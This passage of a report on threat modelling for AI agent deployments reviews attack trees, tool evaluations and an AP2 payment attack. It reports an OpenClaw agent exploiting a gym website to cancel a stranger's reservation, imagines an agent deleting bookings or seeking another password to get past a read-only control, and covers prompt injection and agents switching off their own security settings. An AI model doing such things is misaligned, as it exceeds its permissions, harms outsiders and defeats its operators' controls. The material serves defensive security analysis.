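The analyst can draw the new path by placing "manipulate the support agent" beneath "manipulate the refund agent". The branch then appears in the trees for both agents, which creates the problem of shared leaves for anyone calculating probabilities. If the refund agent also replies to the support agent, each can influence the other, which creates a loop. The branch for each agent then contains the branch for the other, so the full tree would be infinite.

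A graph can contain the loop. The analyst first marks both agents as out of the attacker's reach, then goes through the graph repeatedly, updating the marks until a pass changes nothing. The email channel puts the support agent within reach, and the support agent's messages then put the refund agent within reach. If the developer closed every outside channel, both agents would stay out of reach, however many messages they sent each other.

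MATRA's ratings would still work after this change. Suppose the customer has a High likelihood of manipulating the support agent, and the support agent's message has a Moderate likelihood of manipulating the refund agent. The path is rated Moderate, the lower of the two. Going around the loop adds steps, which cannot raise the lowest rating on a path, so the easiest path never needs a loop.

Repeated messages can still raise the true probability, just as repeated emails can. The number of channels also grows quickly as agents are added. If every agent can write to every other, n agents have n(n − 1) one-way channels, so two agents have two and ten agents have 90.

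Accidents are harder to draw as trees. Suppose a refund seems to fail and two agents are both set to retry it, so the customer receives two refunds. Each agent did what the developer intended. MATRA's tree for an accident starts with a model behaving unexpectedly, but here the fault lies in how the developer divided the work. The analyst would need to include a condition such as "two agents act on the same request", and would find it by studying the procedure rather than the models.

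### When the agent looks for its own route

In August 2026, Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a gym class. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had found that the gym's website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the first person on the waiting list, and its user moved from fourth place to third.

Neither of MATRA's source categories, adversarial and accidental, fits this case well. An adversarial source has intent and chooses a target, but nobody seems to have wanted to harm the person on the waiting list. The accidental category covers hallucinations, but the gym agent's command was correct and worked as intended. The case also falls outside Truong-Le and colleagues' review of attacks on agents, since nobody attacked this agent.

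Something similar could happen on the booking platform. Suppose the developer asks the agent to make a nightly report finish within a minute, and the agent deletes several years of old bookings so that the report has less to read. The command is valid and the report finishes in time, but the records are lost. An analyst could fit this under the broad condition "unexpected model behaviour" by adding a technique such as "harmful means to an assigned task" beside hallucination.

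The scoring would have to change too. Unlike a hallucinated command, an agent pursuing a task may look for a way around a control when a command fails. If the agent might search the workspace for another password, the analyst should rate a read-only database account as if a skilled attacker were testing it. Under MATRA's matrix, a highly capable source has a High fit with every vector, so the second condition could fall no lower than Moderate. If the first condition also stayed at Moderate, the score for corrupted bookings would remain at 6 until the developer removed the other password.

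It therefore makes sense to list the agent as its own threat source. Its capability is the model's skill, its access is its tools, and its assigned tasks take the place of a motive. The analyst can then ask which tasks the agent could complete more easily by doing harm.

The owner's ratings can also leave out harm to outsiders, as the gym case shows. MATRA rates impact by how bad an event would be for the business, and the person who lost a place on the waiting list had no connection with the agent's user. If the booking developer's agent did the same on a competitor's website, the developer might face a legal claim, but the seven assets don't include other people's systems.

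### When to revise the tree

A tree describes a deployment only as it was when the analyst drew it. MITRE warns that OpenClaw's weaknesses are increasingly hard to track because it is changing so fast, and that each new integration gives attackers more ways in. Redrawing all nine trees after every change would be wasteful, so the developer needs to know which parts of them a change affects.

| Change | What to check | Example on the booking platform |
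|---|---|---|
| New tool | Ways out and harmful actions in every tree | A calendar tool can send invitations that contain customer records |
| New permission | The list of assets, then the trees | Access to the payment account puts money at risk |
| New channel | Threat sources and ways in | A public chat group lets strangers write to the agent |
| New model | Ratings that depend on the model's behaviour | A more capable model may resist more injections and find more routes |

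New permissions deserve the most care because they can make new harms possible, as well as new paths to existing harms. For example, if a developer connects the system to a payment account, an analyst who only looks for new leaves on the existing trees will still have no tree for stolen money.

A new model changes only some of the ratings. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested harmful instructions in skills that the user had already installed. When the instructions were text in the skill's description, Claude Opus acted on them in only 3.3% of cases, while weaker models followed them more often. Harmful scripts inside a skill bypassed the model's reasoning in most setups. After testing, a developer who switched to a stronger model could therefore lower the rating for hidden text but should keep the rating for scripts.

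Software updates also matter because they can fix a flaw like the one behind the one-click attack or introduce a new one. Changes outside the system matter too. A customer who loses a dispute with the developer may gain a motive to attack, and a published attack may reduce the skill that a vector requires.

An agent's configuration can change without the developer's knowledge. OpenClaw can edit files, including its own settings, and MITRE reports that malicious content can get an agent to switch off its security features. A developer who revises the tree only after changing the configuration themselves would miss these edits. The developer could keep a copy of the approved settings, the list of installed skills and the account permissions somewhere the agent cannot write, and have a separate program report any difference between that copy and the current configuration.

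## Automated tree building and the evidence on quality

Building an attack tree takes time and specialist knowledge, and two analysts may build different trees for the same system. Software can now do much of this work in minutes. Researchers have begun to measure the quality of the trees it produces, but they mostly ask people or language models whether a tree looks right, and seldom test it by attacking the system it describes.

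### How ThreatForest builds a tree

Researchers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, published ThreatForest in July 2026. It is a set of AI agents that starts from an application's code repository, the collection of files that holds the source code and often the definitions of its cloud services. *ThreatForest* describes five main stages:

1. A scanner agent reads the repository and summarises the application's services, login methods and data flows.
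2. A second agent writes threats in a fixed pattern that names an actor, the actor's access, an action and its consequences.
3. Further agents build trees for the threats, with AND and OR nodes leading down to specific steps.
4. A program compares the wording of each step with the descriptions of techniques in ATT&CK and chooses the most similar one.
5. Another agent writes a mitigation for each technique, and a program estimates the probability of each step.

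Ordinary code checks the form of the output along the way, for example that every threat refers to a component the scanner found. A person can also correct the summary, answer questions about the application and review the threats before the agents build the trees.

An analyst using MATRA consults the catalogues while building the tree, so the catalogues help determine its branches. ThreatForest's model builds the whole tree from the application's summary and what it learned in training, and the program then looks for matching techniques. The tree can therefore contain steps that no catalogue lists, but nothing ensures that it covers every relevant technique. If MITRE adds a new technique to ATT&CK, the program can use it as a label, but the model may have been trained too early to include it in a tree.

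A wrong label doesn't change the shape of the tree, but it affects the mitigations, because ThreatForest writes them for the techniques it has matched. The probability it gives a step also depends partly on how closely the step's wording resembled the catalogue's, even though similar wording is not evidence that an attack would work.

ThreatForest also differs from an impact-first method in that its threats start with an actor. A harm without an attacker, such as bookings cancelled by mistake, therefore does not fit the pattern well.

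### A threat to a chatbot

One of the test applications is a chatbot that stores its conversations in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. ThreatForest wrote a threat in which a malicious insider reads the stored conversations and takes personal information that the chatbot's filters failed to remove. The tree has eight steps, and its main path runs as follows:

1. The insider has permission to use the database.
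2. The insider lists the tables.
3. The insider scans the table of past conversations.
4. The insider extracts personal information from the records.
5. The insider exports it to outside storage.

The program matched the first step to "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code on cloud services. The raters rejected this match because having a permission is a precondition, not a way of executing anything. They accepted "Chat Messages" as the match for scanning the table. Accepting it was generous, because the ATT&CK entry is about finding passwords in chat messages and this insider is looking for personal information.

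The bad match did little damage here. ThreatForest still recommended restricting each component to the tables it needs, which is sensible advice for this application.

More importantly, ThreatForest gives every precondition a probability of 1, so the tree assumes that a malicious insider has the permission. The company would have to check this, among other things, to know whether a known kind of attack is possible in its system. It would have to list the accounts with access to the table and ask who controls them.

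### ThreatForest's scores

Amazon's researchers ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including the chatbot, a healthcare analytics system and a travel booking service. It generated 12 threats for each application and 100 trees in total.

Three language models rated every threat, tree and mitigation on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". The criteria for trees included realism, logic, completeness and usefulness to defenders. A fourth model then checked the ratings and could lower them but not raise them. For technique matches, the raters decided only whether each one was defensible.

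The researchers also tried a much simpler approach, in which one agent produced everything in a single conversation and named the techniques itself. It used the same model, and the same panel rated the results. The table gives the average rating for one application.

| Measure | ThreatForest | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score for threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Score for trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of technique matches accepted | 0.29 | 0.63 |
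| Score for mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps | About 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques | 89 | About 29 |
| Running time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest's trees scored slightly better and were more consistent in depth, but the single agent scored better on everything else the panel rated. ThreatForest's main advantage is producing nearly three times as many steps, which helps only if the extra steps are relevant and distinct. Because ThreatForest builds its trees separately, it can repeat the same weakness in several of them.

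The extra output can require a lot of checking. At these rates, ThreatForest produces about 70 acceptable technique matches and 170 bad ones per application, while the single agent produces about 55 acceptable and 32 bad. Mislabelled preconditions like the chatbot's explain little of the difference. They make up about 100 of the 1,685 steps, so excluding them all would raise ThreatForest's share of acceptable matches to 0.31 at most.

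The researchers conclude that matching by text similarity is the system's weak part. The low score supports this, but the comparison with the single agent is less clear because the two systems labelled different steps. The single agent could name a technique while writing the step, and may have written steps that suited the catalogue, much as an analyst using MATRA would. To isolate the effect of the matching method, the researchers could ask a model to label the steps that ThreatForest had written.

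Researchers have tried training another model to check the matches. It judged 82% of unseen matches correctly, but rejecting every match would have been right 75% of the time.

### Limits of the ThreatForest results

Language models produced all the reported scores. Human experts can review them afterwards, but the published figures do not depend on that review. The three model raters on the panel agreed closely. When a model from a different family scored a sample of the same items, its scores were within one grade of the panel's 97.6% of the time but matched exactly only about half the time. Agreement within one grade is easy to reach, because two raters who used only "acceptable" and "good" would always achieve it.

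The sample applications were small enough for one expert to review in a single pass, and the researchers warn against applying the numbers to larger systems. The trees for travel booking, the closest of the seven applications to the developer's platform, scored lowest, at 0.56. The chatbot had 12 threats but only nine trees, so at least three threats seem to have had no tree. The researchers did not measure how often the agents invented impossible steps.

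ThreatForest ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. A newer model might build better trees, but the matching score might not improve, because a separate program does the matching.

The most important limit is that nobody attacked the applications. The raters judged whether the trees were realistic and complete by comparing them with the scanner's summary. If the scanner missed a database that outsiders could reach, the raters would have had little chance of noticing the missing path. The researchers plan to check the paths with tools that imitate known attacks.

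### ThreatFinderAI

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, an earlier tool that starts from a diagram and uses catalogues to find the threats. The user chooses a main asset and security property, then draws the system with 72 symbols for AI components such as training data, prompts and models. The tool reads the assets from the drawing and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The graph combines ATLAS with catalogues from OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and connects each threat to the assets it affects and the stage of development at which it occurs. The user selects the relevant threats and sees suggested controls.

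ThreatFinderAI then helps the user estimate the financial loss from the remaining risk. The user gives ranges for how often an event might occur and how much it might cost, along with a level of confidence. The tool simulates 100,000 possible outcomes and shows how the losses are distributed.

Von der Assen and colleagues tried this with a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The tool found ten assets in the drawing, and the firm's interest in confidentiality reduced these to four. The architect who drew the system examined customer information and found three relevant threats:

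- Customer information could leak to the model's provider through the prompts.
- The model's output could contain sensitive data.
- Someone could steal the records from the existing customer database.

The firm already faced the third threat, so the analysis concentrated on the first two.

One estimate concerned a legal dispute over copyrighted material in a letter. The inputs, with 95% confidence, were zero or one dispute in ten years at a cost of 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs. The simulation's pessimistic result, which losses should exceed only 20% of the time, was 582,141 francs. This is roughly the cost of two disputes, although a second dispute was very unlikely under the inputs. An owner should therefore compare a simulation's results with its input ranges.

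### The user experiment and an outside test

To test the tool with users, von der Assen and colleagues first had four experts analyse a platform for sharing clinical data. The experts found 44 threats, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's knowledge graph.

Seven people then used ThreatFinderAI to analyse the same platform. Two had master's degrees in data science, three had degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one was a lawyer. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The experts judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist. The participants rated the tool's usability from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

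This shows that some people without security training can recognise relevant threats when a tool suggests them. It is weaker evidence that they can judge which threats apply, because someone who accepted every suggestion would also find everything on the experts' list. The published results do not include the number of irrelevant threats each participant kept.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ThreatFinderAI independently in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied it and two other methods, one of them *ADMIn*, to a company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They then compared the threats each method identified with OWASP's list for language models. Nine of the ten categories applied to the system, and ThreatFinderAI covered four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information,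 poisoning, and unbounded consumption. None of the three methods identified excessive agency or threats from suppliers.

Excessive agency is a serious category to miss when the system is an agent. The result also shows how much a tool's apparent quality depends on what it is compared against. Most participants in the first experiment found everything on the experts' list, while in the second the tool covered fewer than half of the applicable OWASP categories. Neither standard shows which attacks would succeed.

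Seven members of the company's development team read a report of the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest of the three methods on every question, including one about the effort it would take to use regularly. They had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions.

### Testing against known weaknesses

ThreMoLIA, another tool that uses a language model, has been tested against weaknesses known to exist. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed the tool in *ThreMoLIA* and noted that researchers had no agreed benchmark for threat models. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, using two applications deliberately built with weaknesses for training purposes. One is a cloud application with seven weaknesses, and the other is an online bank with 63, including ten in its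 AI customer support.

ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's threat modelling tool received descriptions and diagrams of each application, but not the lists of weaknesses. For each weakness, an expert then decided whether any of the threats the tools produced described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Tool and information supplied | Cloud application | Online bank |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
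| ThreMoLIA, basic description | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, some project documents | Not needed | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, more project documents | Not needed | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | Not needed | 58 of 63 |

ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten weaknesses in the AI customer support system, while Microsoft's tool found none of them. Combining two runs gave a better result than either run alone, so Adamov and colleagues suggest that combining several runs can reveal more threats.

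This is a better test of coverage than asking raters whether a threat model looks complete. But Adamov and colleagues counted only the weaknesses found, so a tool could improve its score by producing a very long list that includes irrelevant threats. Both applications are public, and GPT-5, the model behind ThreMoLIA, may have been trained on them, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk. The test also does not check whether a tool can combine individual weaknesses into a path to a particular harm.

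In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing complete paths. They studied AP2, Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, listed 48 threats, and rated eight of them High in at least one architecture. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

In one attack, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. An update has made the agent's purchase checker too lenient. A dishonest merchant claims the purchase may need an authorisation of up to $80, and the merchant's software returns a price range that allows this. The checker accepts this claim, the user approves the purchase because no warning appears, and the merchant charges $80. The attack fails if any of its three steps is missing, so it has the structure of an AND node.

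These demonstrations show that the threats rated High were real dangers. The published demonstrations cover only those threats, so they cannot show whether lower-rated threats would have been harder to carry out. The researchers also built the system they attacked, so the results do not show how often real deployments have the same weaknesses.

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether eight independent experts would reproduce their severity ratings. This test measures agreement about threats already listed, and analysts who agree on their severity may still disagree about which threats belong on the list.

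*SynAT* (2026) describes a tool that builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts reviewed 121 of the tool's trees and rejected 19, 13 because Huawei's knowledge base already contained the attack and six because they were hard to understand. The other 102 were good enough for a general reference collection, which is a lower standard than correctly describing one deployment.

### An experiment to fill the gap

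The evidence for MATRA is thinner still. It consists of one modelled deployment, and Van hamme and colleagues report no comparison between analysts and no attempts to carry out the attacks they predict. Varonis showed that ordinary emails could make OpenClaw send out data, which supports one of the predicted paths but was not a test of the method. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using security tests and operating logs to improve the likelihood ratings, which would help with the leaves already in a tree but would not reveal how many were missing.

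A better experiment would use two working copies of the booking platform, filled with invented customers and identical except for one setting. The email plugin would pass attachments to the agent in the first copy and discard them in the second. A general list of threats to email agents would be the same for both copies, but a good tree would include the attachment as a way in for the first and mark it closed for the second.

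The researchers would randomly assign analysts to a version and a method, without telling them about the difference. Some would use MATRA, some would use STRIDE or OWASP's list, and some would review trees from ThreatForest. Everyone would have the same diagrams, code, settings and time.

To measure agreement, the researchers could divide the number of leaves that two analysts share by the number of distinct leaves they list between them. If one lists nine leaves, the other lists 11, and seven are the same, the overlap is 7 / 13, or 54%. The researchers should first compare the harms that the analysts chose, then give everyone the same harm and compare the trees. Otherwise, analysts who chose different harms would appear to disagree about everything beneath those harms.

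One group of testers, who had not seen the trees, would look for any way to cause the harms. Another would try the paths that the analysts had predicted, as well as some that the analysts had marked closed. Both groups would need many attempts with varied prompts. Suppose the analysts predict 20 paths, 15 of them work, and the testers find 18 working paths in all, including those 15. Then 75% of the predictions were right, and the analysts found 83% of the known working paths.

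The testers could use the same platform to check whether MATRA's scores for controls are useful. They could repeat the attacks with each set of controls and see whether the success rates fell where the scores did.

Accidents need a separate test because there is no attack to attempt. The researchers could give the agent thousands of ordinary requests and compare the database before and after each one. If it made no harmful mistakes in 3,000 requests, the true rate for requests of that kind would probably be below one in 1,000.
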